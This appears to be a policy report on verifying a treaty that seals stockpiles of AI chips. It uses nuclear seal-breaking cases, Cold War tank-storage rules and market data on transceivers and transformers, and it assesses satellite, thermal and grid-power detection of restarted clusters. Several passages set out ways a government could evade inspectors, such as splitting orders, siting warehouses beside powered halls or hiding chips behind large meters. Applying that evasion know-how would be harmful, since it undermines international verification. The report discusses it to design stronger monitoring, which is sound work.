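Two governments have removed seals from nuclear equipment while inspectors were in the country, and the IAEA recorded both cases almost day by day. One was North Korea, which had frozen a small reactor, a fuel factory and a plant for extracting plutonium at Nyongbyon (also spelled Yongbyon) under a 1994 agreement with the United States. Inspectors had stayed there since. Before North Korea removed the seals, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the United States announced in October 2002 that North Korea had acknowledged a secret uranium programme, and in November the international body supplying the country with fuel oil under the agreement decided to stop deliveries.

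On 12 December North Korea wrote that it would lift the freeze and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). The agency urged North Korea to leave them in place and proposed a meeting of experts. Two days later North Korea replied that the matter was not for discussion with the agency.

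On 21 December, North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor. They moved on to the pond holding more than 8,000 spent fuel rods on the 22nd, the fuel factory on the 23rd, and the plutonium plant on the 23rd and 24th. The IAEA official in charge of the inspectors later recalled that the North Koreans had covered the cameras and pointed them at the wall. North Korea told the inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months.

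The inspectors were still there to see some of the preparations. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) reported that North Korea had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor by 26 December. A day later, PBS NewsHour (2002) put the number at about 2,000. North Korea decided on the 27th to expel the inspectors, and the last two were due to leave on the 31st.

After that, other governments had to rely largely on satellites. Wolfsthal (2003), in *Getting Back to Go*, discussed news reports that American satellites had detected trucks moving fuel rods at the site. The trucks might have been taking spent rods to the plutonium plant, fresh rods to the reactor, or both. These possibilities had quite different implications, and inspectors could probably have determined what was happening.

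On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's Board of Governors called on North Korea to cooperate. It referred the case to the UN Security Council on 12 February, 53 days after the first seals were cut. The Security Council expressed "concern" on 9 April, more than six weeks after the latest restart date that North Korea had given. North Korea had also announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective 11 January, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It reported its first nuclear test in October 2006.

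### Iran, 2006

Iran suspended uranium enrichment in November 2003. On 3 January 2006 it told the IAEA it would resume research from 9 January, and on 7 January it asked the agency to remove seals at three sites. The seals covered centrifuge parts, special metals, manufacturing and testing equipment, and two cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich (IAEA, 2006). Iran removed the seals itself on 10 and 11 January while inspectors watched.

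Iran then began renovating the gas system at its pilot plant in Natanz. It fed gas into a single centrifuge on 11 February and into a linked group of ten on 15 February, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006). Larger groups took longer to start. The Institute for Science and International Security (2006) noted that Iran had finished installing 164 linked centrifuges in 2003 but had never run them with gas. They were running by mid-November 2006, judging by a later IAEA report (2007).

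The IAEA could date each step of enrichment at the pilot plant because cameras and seals still covered the process. It could not effectively monitor the research elsewhere, because the parts and raw materials were no longer under seal. A chip owner could create a similar gap by leaving the cameras running in the main hall but breaking the seals on a store of network parts.

The diplomatic response was faster than in the North Korean case. The foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom called for a special meeting of the IAEA's Board, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The Board had the case reported to the Security Council on 4 February, a week before the first centrifuge ran. Two days after the Board's decision, Iran responded by ending its voluntary inspection measures and asking the agency to remove the extra cameras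 and seals by mid-February, which reduced what inspectors could see.

| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 12 December 2002 | 3 January 2006 |
| First seals removed | 21 December, 9 days later | 10 January, 7 days later |
| Renewed operation | Planned for one to two months after the seals were cut | 11 February, 32 days after the first seals came off |
| Case sent to the Security Council | 12 February 2003, 53 days after the first seals | 4 February 2006, 25 days after the first seals |

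Both governments gave about a week's notice, probably because both claimed a right to act. A government restarting AI chips might make a similar claim and announce it in advance, but one relying on speed would have no reason to. In both cases, other governments learned almost at once that the seals had been removed, and neither country stopped, so faster detection would probably have made little difference. Two cases are limited evidence, and the record would not include any government that defeated a seal without being detected.

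### Storage rules for tanks

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries concluded at the end of the Cold War, limited the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in active units but let countries keep more in designated storage sites. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) describes the treaty's concern with large offensives and surprise attacks. FAS's commentary, *Article IX*, explains that moving equipment out of active units lowers its readiness and so makes a surprise attack harder. Storing AI chips in place does little to lower their readiness or to make a surprise restart harder.

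The treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts, required a continuous fence around each site, with at most three gates for equipment. A country had to give 42 days' notice before removing anything, and state the numbers, dates, destination and intended use. Under this rule, the countries on each side could together have at most 550 tanks, 1,000 armoured vehicles and 300 artillery pieces out of storage at once, and had to return them within 42 days unless they were being rebuilt.

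The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before chips are moved, a third as long, and has no comparable cap on removals. A cap would be useful because paperwork could not excuse a removal that exceeded it. If an owner could take out only 2,000 chips at a time, a convoy carrying 20,000 would be a breach (both numbers are illustrative).

The tank rules also let a country remove items for maintenance without notice, up to 10% of each category at a site or ten items, whichever was less. Ten servers would hold 80 H100s, which is far too few for a serious breakout but five times the cluster size at which the MIRI draft's rules begin to apply.

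The commentary also notes that countries were free to put a storage site next to an active unit. Negotiators on AI would do well to close this gap. If a chip warehouse stands beside a powered hall, forklifts can move the chips across a yard, replacing the longer lorry journey that gate monitors are meant to detect.

These rules do not bind a country that leaves the treaty. Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, according to European Pravda's *Russia Completely Withdraws from Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (2023).

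### Does a broken seal come too late?

One could object that seals give warning too late, because an owner can stock spare parts and train staff before cutting one, and then needs only a short time to get the chips running. The next table tests this objection for seals that report within a day, using the breakout times calculated earlier and two illustrative response times (own calculation, in days).

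| Storage | Warning time, W | Margin if R is 45 | Margin if R is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-place | 35–58 | −10 to 13 | −55 to −32 |
| Stripped | 44–84 | −1 to 39 | −46 to −6 |
| Warehouse | 52–97 | 7 to 52 | −38 to 7 |

The objection is right about in-place storage unless other governments can act within about five weeks. If they take 45 days, the objection is weaker for stripped storage, where that is fast enough in nearly the whole range, and it fails for warehouses. If they take 90 days, the objection holds in almost every case.

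How much a seal helps also depends on what others would have noticed without it. If their first clear sign were the whole cluster running at full load on day S, they would have only the run time left to respond, which is 29 days for 100,000 chips and 3 days for a million. A seal that reports within a day would give them almost S more days, or about a week for the fastest in-place restart and up to ten weeks for the slowest restart from a warehouse.

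Inspectors could gain further warning time by sealing the hall the chips came from as well as the chips. An owner who has moved chips to a warehouse may need up to 30 days to clear and check the emptied hall before a restart, and can legally do this work in advance if the hall is unsealed. Seals would make opening the hall a forbidden act, so day 0 would come up to 30 days earlier and warning time would grow by the same amount. Sealing the parts taken out of stripped racks would help less, because the owner could buy replacements.

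### Losing access

Even if inspectors see no broken seal, they can also lose the ability to monitor a site, for instance because the owner stops admitting them or the data stop arriving. Baker and colleagues note that others could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Other governments would then not have to prove what is happening inside the site.

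But lost access can have other causes. In Ukraine, the IAEA's remote systems helped it track nuclear material at sites its inspectors struggled to reach. An agreement that treated every missed visit as a breach would have produced false alarms there, at least at sites without remote equipment.

Governments can also wait too long to restore inspectors' access. The IAEA stopped all its inspection work on the ground in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). A later Board document (IAEA, 2026) records grave concern that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year, which left verification long overdue by its normal standards. Every breakout time calculated here for stored chips with a building ready is under 100 days, so a deadline for restoring access would have to be a matter of days, especially for in-place storage.

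When access ends, other governments know only that the chips were off at the last check, so to be safe they must assume that day 0 came right after it. With nightly reporting, this moves day 0 back by at most a day. If inspectors visit only every 90 days, an owner who turns them away may have been running the chips for weeks, or may have finished already. Frequent checks therefore help governments find broken seals sooner and, if the owner refuses access, narrow down when day 0 could have been.

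Inspectors who return after a gap in inspections can recount the chips, and checking a sample would quickly show whether many were missing. The count would not show what the chips had computed in the meantime.

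## Purchases of transceivers, cooling equipment and electrical gear

Most of the equipment an owner needs to restart stripped or warehoused chips is sold openly, and inspectors at the storage site would not see the purchases. Connecting 100,000 H100s takes about 300,000 optical transceivers. In 2026 the world's factories ship that many in less than two days, so the purchase would be hard to pick out. If an agreement had ended most AI construction, the same purchase could be a large share of a year's sales.

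### Parts and quantities

The equipment an owner has to buy depends on what inspectors removed or, for warehoused chips, on whether a hall is ready. Transceivers sit at both ends of every fibre cable, and the cables lead to switches, which pass data between servers. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant distribution units pump liquid through the servers and transfer the heat to the building's water circuit, where chillers remove it. Transformers lower the grid's voltage in stages, and switchgear, mostly large circuit breakers, connects and protects the circuits.

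NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists the parts for a cluster of 127 servers, or 1,016 H100s. The network that joins the chips has 48 switches, 2,040 cables and 2,044 transceivers. A stockpile of 100,000 chips is 98.4 times as large (own calculation):

2,044 transceivers × 98.4 ≈ 201,000

2,040 cables × 98.4 ≈ 201,000

This would give the owner 98 separate clusters. Joining them takes a third tier of switches, with about one more cable and one more transceiver per chip, so the total is about 300,000 of each. One transceiver per cable is enough, even though every cable has two ends, because each transceiver serves two cables.

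In a three-tier network, each chip takes up five switch ports: one for its own cable and two for each of the two cables between tiers. To connect 100,000 chips with 128-port switches, the owner needs 100,000 × 5 ÷ 128, or about 3,900 switches. Three tiers of the 64-port switches in NVIDIA's list would not be enough, because they can fully connect only 65,536 H100s, and a fourth tier raises the number of transceivers by a third (Patel and Nishball, 2024, *100,000 H100 Clusters*).

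An owner could also manage with far fewer transceivers. Patel and Nishball describe designs that link chips to the nearest switch with copper, which needs no transceivers, and others in which the top tier of the network carries only a seventh of the traffic. Combining the two would cut the number of transceivers to about 114,000, but would probably slow training somewhat. Newer chips also reduce the number. Nvidia's rack-sized systems need as many transceivers per chip as before, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia’s Optical Boogeyman*, but if each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the owner has only 40,000 chips to connect and needs 120,000 transceivers.

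The power and cooling quantities are rougher and use assumed unit sizes. Patel and Nishball put the cluster's power at about 150 MW, not counting cooling. If cooling adds a quarter and each local transformer carries 2.5 MW, the site needs 150 × 1.25 ÷ 2.5 = 75 local transformers, plus two or three much larger ones at the substation. It also needs 150 coolant distribution units, at 1 MW each, and 75 chillers, at 2 MW each.

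### The 2026 market

DQIndia's *AI data centers ignite laser shortage wave* reports a TrendForce forecast that worldwide shipments of transceivers running at 800 gigabits a second or more, the kind in NVIDIA's design, will rise from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026. The forecast is consistent with the almost 20 million transceivers, including slower 400-gigabit models, that Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) counts for the first quarter.

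For electrical gear, the best unit counts cover only the United States. The American Public Power Association reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the largest American data centres to go from 1,573 local transformers in 2025 to 9,395 in 2030, and from 786 sets of medium-voltage switchgear to 4,698. Growth at a constant yearly rate would mean about 2,250 transformers and 1,120 sets of switchgear in 2026. At the same ratio of two transformers to each set of switchgear, the restarted cluster would need about 38 sets.

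| Part | Needed for 100,000 H100s | Sales for comparison, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | 300,000 | 63 million worldwide | 0.5% |
| Switches | 3,900 | No unit count; sales follow transceivers | Probably similar |
| Local transformers | 75 | 2,250 for the largest US data centres | 3% |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 38 sets | 1,120 sets for the largest US data centres | 3% |
| Coolant distribution units | 150 | No unit count | Unknown |
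| Chillers | 75 | No unit count; many industrial buyers | Probably very small |

None of these orders would be large enough to attract attention. The contents of the cooling order might not look unusual either, since Supermicro already sells a liquid-cooled design for more than 100,000 chips, built from standard units of 32 servers. Fibre cables would be the least noticeable item.

The transceivers would not be expensive. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) values that year's market at $26 billion, which works out at roughly $400 per transceiver and $124 million for the whole cluster. Patel and Nishball put the servers alone at more than $4 billion. A government that already owns the servers could easily afford to keep a spare network.

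Getting the parts quickly is harder. Lumentum and Coherent hold most of the world's capacity for making indium phosphide lasers. In July, *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026) reported that supply was 30% below what customers needed. By October, Lumentum had sold out until early 2029, and its chief executive said that new capacity takes three to five years to build (Zhang, 2026, *Lumentum CEO: Optical Devices Sold Out to 2029*). A new buyer might therefore wait a long time, at least for transceivers for the longer links. The short-range transceivers in NVIDIA's list normally use lasers made of a different material, but they reach only about 50 metres, which is too short for many links in a cluster this size.

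Existing customers are in a better position because many have signed long-term contracts to secure indium phosphide (Liu, 2026, *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*). A government could take over deliveries already due to one of its own companies without any maker receiving a new order.

Electrical gear has even longer lead times. Wood Mackenzie puts them at 18 to 36 months for critical components. Large transformers took 128 weeks on average in mid-2025, according to POWER Magazine, although smaller ones had become easier to get. By May 2026, the wait for high-capacity units had reached as much as four years, pv magazine (2026) reported. If a restart depends on a new substation, the transformer order could come years before day 0. But utilities also order two or three large transformers for growing towns, so such an order alone would not show that a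 restart is planned.

### If AI construction has ended

An agreement strict enough to seal 100,000 chips would probably also end most purchases of equipment for new clusters. Lumentum's chief executive has said that telecom companies order lasers by the hundred, while Nvidia and the largest cloud companies want hundreds of millions (Xu 2026, *InP Shortage Will Be Worse than Memory*). The comparison is loose, but the market for the fastest transceivers clearly depends on AI. TrendForce counted only 26.5 million transceivers of all kinds in 2023, compared with more than 92 million in 2026 (I-Connect007, *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026*).

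The next table shows how an order for 300,000 would compare with what is left of the market. The remaining shares are illustrative.

| Remaining demand for 800-gigabit and faster transceivers | Sales a year | The order as a share of a year's sales | Days of world sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, as in 2026 | 63 million | 0.5% | 2 |
| 10% | 6.3 million | 5% | 17 |
| 1% | 630,000 | 48% | 174 |

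A large cloud company could still plausibly place the order at 10%, but at 1% almost every maker would know about it. The actual figure would depend on how much AI the agreement lets owners keep running, because the permitted sites would need spares. If those sites held a million chips with three links each, they would have three million links. If a link lasts five years on average, as Patel and Nishball assume for the links next to the chips, and every failure uses up one transceiver, the sites would need 600,000 replacements a year.

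After a halt, many buyers would still need transformers and chillers for other uses. Data centres bought under 2% of American electrical equipment in 2020, according to the American Public Power Association, and even Wood Mackenzie's high forecast for 2030 puts their share at 40%. Utilities, factories and solar farms would go on buying most of the rest. Purchases of transceivers and switches would therefore be a clearer sign of a restart, although electrical gear takes longer to arrive and so would have to be ordered earlier.

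A halt would also make the parts easier to obtain. Factories would have idle lines, and distributors would have unsold stock. One week of 2026 transceiver output is enough for four clusters of 100,000 chips. Electrical gear ordered before the agreement could keep arriving for two or three years under contracts that were legal when the owner signed them. Unless the agreement required an inventory of these parts at the start, an owner could have a complete set without ordering anything new.

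### Who sees an order, and when

The next table describes an open purchase from a foreign maker. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Illicit Trade Networks* follows illegal purchases through the same stages of ordering, payment and shipping.

| Who | Earliest point | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Maker or distributor | Enquiry | Type, quantity, requested date, and often the site |
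| Bank | Contract, when the buyer pays a deposit | Names and amounts, but usually little about the goods |
| Export-control office | Licence application, before shipment | Goods and declared use, if the part needs a licence |
| Customs | Shipment and arrival | Goods, weight, value, and sender and recipient |
| Site inspectors | Delivery | What arrives at a site they can enter |
| Intelligence services | Any stage, or never | Depends on what they are watching |

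Among suppliers, the manufacturer learns the most about a purchase and learns it first. Engineers have to ask what a large transformer will power before they can design it. A distributor, however, can sell transceivers without knowing where they will be used. Patel and Nishball note that some switches accept transceivers and cables from any supplier, which would let a buyer split an order among many companies, each of which would see only part of it.

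Learning of a purchase when the contract is signed, rather than at delivery, could give other governments enough time to respond. Suppose that an owner of stripped chips orders parts 90 days before cutting the seals on day 0, and that analysts need 30 days to conclude what the order is for (both numbers are illustrative). If the maker reports the contract at once, analysts reach their conclusion on day −60. Given the 45–85 days of breakout time calculated earlier for stripped storage, other governments then have 105–145 days of warning. If they first notice the delivery on day 0, analysts reach their conclusion on day 30, which leaves 15–55 days. If a response takes 90 days, governments have 15–55 days to spare in the first case and are 35–75 days short in the second.

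A report from the maker helps much less if the owner bought the parts a year or more ahead, because analysts would have had no reason to connect the purchase with a restart.

Most of the people in the table would not see an order for parts made at home. Innolight and Eoptolink, both Chinese, earned more from data-centre optics in 2025 than any other companies, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026). A Chinese government order to either company would not cross a border, though some of the lasers inside the transceivers might. The United States relies more on foreign makers for large transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would supply 80% of its power transformers and 50% of its smaller distribution transformers in 2025, so foreign makers and customs offices could see many American orders.

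An owner with permitted data centres could reuse switches and transceivers from them, leaving no purchase to detect. Removing the equipment would take labour and lose the owner some business. Inspectors at those sites might notice data halls shutting down, but only if the agreement let them inspect more than the chips.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Analysts may misread a purchase even when they see it early. In 2001 and 2002 Iraq tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most American intelligence agencies concluded that the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, and relied mainly on this conclusion when they judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. According to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, analysts inferred the tubes' purpose from the high price Iraq had paid and did not consider other explanations.

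The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its programme and dissented from the joint assessment, as the Arms Control Association recounts. The Energy Department, which had the government's main centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges but still agreed that the programme was under way. A senior intelligence officer later said this position had "made sense politically", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

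The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Two years later, an official commission found that the tubes were for conventional rockets and that most of the agencies had been wrong. The commission blamed poor technical analysis and too little knowledge of the weapons involved, in a finding reproduced by OnTheIssues.

Price would be just as weak a sign for AI parts. A Wood Mackenzie analyst told the American Public Power Association that makers of electrical gear have gone back to customers with year-old orders to demand 20% more, and that the largest data-centre companies pay because opening late would cost them more. Nearly everyone in the business is in a hurry in 2026, so overpaying for transformers would do little to distinguish a buyer preparing to restart a stockpile.

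### North Korea's aluminium tubes

North Korea was also buying aluminium tubes in the same period, and in this case American analysts were right about their purpose. AFP's *NKorea Obtains Aluminium Pipes From Russia For Uranium Program* (2005) reports that North Korea obtained 150 tons from Russia and sought another 200 from Germany, where the authorities seized a shipment in April 2003 because the traders had no export permit. American officials knew of the purchases months before they confronted North Korea in October 2002.

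Arms Control Wonk (2014) explains that analysts combined North Korea's tube purchases with evidence about the network of A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology abroad. North Korea had also tried to buy electrical frequency converters, which centrifuges need, from a Japanese company, according to Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program*. In 2008 American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on tubes that North Korea had offered as proof of their innocent use. Two years later, North Korean officials showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with 2,000 centrifuges, and its size and sophistication stunned him (Hecker 2010).

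The purchases were a much poorer guide to scale and timing. Heinonen's *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020) notes that those from around 2002–2003 could have been enough for 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges. That is several times as many as Hecker saw. The Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* warns that tubes alone do not reliably show that a plant exists or how far its construction has got. Eight years before they saw the hall, other governments knew roughly what North Korea wanted, but not when the hall would run.

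For stored chips, the comparable evidence would be several purchases that fit together. Purchases of transceivers, switches and cooling units in the right proportions for 100,000 chips, all going to places near one warehouse, would be hard to explain as parts of separate projects. Analysts would still have to ask what an owner who didn't plan to restart the chips might buy, the kind of question they neglected in Iraq.

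### Supplier lists

Governments already watch sales of equipment that a country would need to make nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, keeps two lists. The first covers nuclear material and equipment specially designed for nuclear use. The second, which members added in 1992 after inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme, covers goods that also have other uses, such as high-strength aluminium and frequency converters. Exporters need a licence to sell anything on either list, and members tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that the buyer cannot simply try another country.

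A list like this works best for goods that the buyer cannot easily make or replace. According to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, Hecker thought materials and equipment limited North Korea's ability to build more plants. The requirements he named included high-strength steel, ring magnets and bearings.

Proposals for AI agreements have paid little attention to supporting equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Most would track chips from the factory, and two would use financial intelligence, but the comparison has no category for transceivers, cooling or electrical gear. The proposals focus on chips because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Transceivers have many more makers. Cignal AI covers about 40 companies in its reports on optical components.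 The lasers inside longer-range transceivers come mostly from two companies, so laser sales would be easier to track.

An AI agreement could use two lists as well. The first would cover fast transceivers, their lasers and large switches, which have few uses outside data centres. Makers would report every big sale of these. The second would cover transformers, chillers and coolant distribution units. Hospitals and factories also order this equipment, and reporting every sale would give inspectors too many orders to check, so the reporting rule for this list could apply only to deliveries near declared stockpiles or to emptied AI halls.

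Two features of the nuclear system would need to change. Its lists cover exports, but an AI list would have to include domestic sales too, or countries that make their own parts would escape it. Makers of AI parts would also have to report faster, within days of signing a contract. Countries that have accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, which widens inspectors' access, report exports of specially designed nuclear equipment every quarter, within 60 days after the quarter ends. An export on the first day of a quarter can therefore go unreported for about 150 days, which is longer than any breakout time calculated here for chips with a building ready.

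If buyers had to report purchases of 10,000 or more transceivers, enough to connect about 3,300 H100s, there could be up to 6,300 reports a year in a market the size of 2026's. If the market shrank to 1% of that size, there would be at most 63, few enough for inspectors to visit every buyer (own calculation; the threshold is illustrative). Buyers could still split their orders to stay below the threshold, so the rule would have to count each buyer's total purchases over a year or more.

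## Power connections, construction and heat

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts before cooling, more than most local substations can supply. Connecting that much power to an empty site usually takes a year or more, and much of the work happens outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. A closed data centre that has kept its connection needs none of this work. If its owner refills it with stored chips, outside observers may notice nothing until the chips start giving off heat.

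### Supplying and cooling the cluster

The cluster's 12,500 servers are rated at 10.2 kilowatts (kW) each, or 127.5 MW in total. Network equipment and other computers add about 14%, bringing the total to 145 MW, according to the rule in *Methodology*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to estimating the size of data centres from public evidence. Cooling and power losses add another 20–40% at peak, for a total of 174–203 MW (own calculation). Average use is lower because servers rarely reach their rated power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes 80% of the rating plus 60% for cooling, which gives about 160 MW for the whole site.

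According to Parshall, high-voltage transmission lines in the American grid carry from tens of megawatts to gigawatts, while local substations handle 10–100 MW and split it among feeder lines of about 6 MW each. The cluster would need more than 25 feeders, so in practice it needs its own substation on a transmission line, with large transformers and switchgear. It also needs smaller transformers beside the halls. Most data centres also have diesel generators for power cuts, but a government could leave these out to save time. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which chillers or cooling towers release outdoors.

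Estimates of the wait for a large transformer differ widely. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest. A newsletter post, *The IEA Weighs in*, cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure of two to three years, and pv magazine reported four years for high-capacity units. The average wait for switchgear was 44 weeks in mid-2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also identifies grid connections and new transmission lines as bottlenecks. Cooling towers and diesel generators have many other industrial buyers and probably arrive sooner.

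An owner can avoid the grid by generating power on site, but new gas turbines take longer to arrive than transformers. The IEA puts the wait at five years. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) reports six years, after orders reached 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with factory capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts. But xAI got turbines on trailers to Memphis within months, so an owner who can rent turbines, buy used ones or take them from a power station need not wait that long.

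The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 18 to 30 months for a whole site, from concept to commissioning. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for gigawatt-scale projects. These times reflect the 2026 boom and would probably shorten after a halt, because AI companies would no longer be competing for the same equipment.

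### Signs at each stage of building

Overhead imagery can't show a transformer that is still on order, although its manufacturer knows about it. Construction is easier to follow. In the next table, the sequence of stages comes from the Federation of American Scientists, and the information on permits comes mostly from Epoch AI. The entries on utilities are this report's own inferences.

| Stage | Satellite images | Utility and permit records |
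|---|---|---|
| Planning | Nothing | Request for power; applications for building and air-quality permits |
| Clearing and foundations | Bare ground, site outline, sometimes the planned rows of racks | Building permits |
| Steel, roof and walls | Size of the halls, which may still look like warehouses | Few new records |
| Cooling, generators and substation | The equipment that distinguishes a data centre | Number and capacity of generators; work on the new connection |
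| Switching on | Heat and more vehicles | A steep rise in load |

The Federation of American Scientists followed one site of about the right size, a 100 MW data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 show construction yards, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. The outline of the site was visible on 14 October 2024. Khazna said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The roof was well advanced by November 2025, and Khazna expected to finish the first phase in December 2026. An analyst could have seen the outline about 26 months before the first phase was due to finish, and would have had reason to doubt the company's dates.

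The purpose of a building like this is uncertain until the outdoor equipment arrives. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. The cooling also indicates the size of the load. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimates of how much power a site's computers can draw are within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough that an analyst could tell whether a new hall might have enough power for the whole stockpile or only a small part of it.

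Permits can reveal plans before anyone clears the land, because American owners need an air-quality permit for diesel generators or gas turbines. But records can be wrong or missing. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at xAI's Memphis site, where the company had sought permission for 15. A government preparing a breakout could also keep its permits secret. Equipment can also be hard to see from outside, since substations in some countries are inside buildings and some of Amazon's data centres have no obvious external cooling equipment.

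Ordinary images are much less useful once a site is finished, because little changes except the number of vehicles. Heat is a better sign of operation. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and cooling run constantly. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to help determine when sites start operating, but drones need access to the airspace. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which should be fine enough to distinguish a hall from its neighbours. The reliability of this method for data centres is still uncertain, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends research on it.

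### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated the smallest site that each detection method can find. They conclude that outsiders can usually detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody is hiding them, and that the chance of detection falls sharply below that size.

Larger sites are easier to identify by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, but its building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. A row of towers beside a building that small is unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

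The main evidence for the 10 MW figure is a test of a satellite classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in a small sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

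A hall for 100,000 H100s is more than ten times the size below which detection becomes difficult, so an undisguised one should be easy to find. Finding one that has been deliberately hidden is much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents but cannot rule it out. Public searches miss many sites even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

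Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips, whereas inspectors of a sealed stockpile have already counted the chips and know where they are. The inspectors may not know about an empty hall prepared to house the chips after a breakout. Tracking chips from the factory would not reveal such a hall, because it contains none, so its construction and its power connection are the main outward signs.

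### Finding hidden loads on the grid

Parshall looks for far smaller sites, using electricity data instead of images. The smallest has 16 H100s, the number at which the MIRI draft's rules begin to apply. With cooling, it draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households.

If the site has its own meter, inspectors can identify it by its steady load. Most businesses use much less power at night, so their average load is about half their peak. A training site runs day and night, so its average is close to its peak. Parshall examined 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW and found only six where the average was typically above 90% of the peak. The sample was not random and consisted mostly of university and public buildings, but a model of all American buildings gave an even lower share. Inspectors could visit the few buildings that fit the pattern.

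A site behind a larger customer's meter is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that the host must draw at least five times as much power as the hidden site, since a smaller host's bill would change noticeably. About 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips under this rule. An owner who wanted to complete 10²⁶ operations in two years would need about 130 of these sites, and inspectors making 2,649 random visits a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If inspectors had only an even chance of detecting the chips when they visited such a site, they would need 5,297 visits a year. American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

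A breakout from a stockpile would have to be much faster than that, and speed makes scattered sites easier to find. Running 100,000 chips in groups of 16 requires 6,250 hosts. By Parshall's formula, 113 random visits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (own calculation, ignoring the efficiency lost by training across so many sites). Putting the whole cluster behind one meter would require a host that draws about 800 MW. Parshall counts only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, that average at least 150 MW.

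Five of those fifty sites could each hide 20,000 chips. Inspectors who visited 22 of the fifty at random would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the five. A team visiting one site each working day would need about a month (own calculation). The visits are useful only if they start before the chips leave the warehouse, and inspectors could simply put meters at all fifty sites instead.

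Parshall's precedent is electricity theft in British Columbia. By the early 2010s cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 97 MW, from BC Hydro, the province's utility. Parshall estimates from police records that the theft involved 3,000 to 4,800 sites, each with 20–32 kW of lighting. BC Hydro installed smart meters and later compared the power entering each feeder with the total billed to customers on that feeder. It credits the smart-meter programme with cutting theft by more than 80%.

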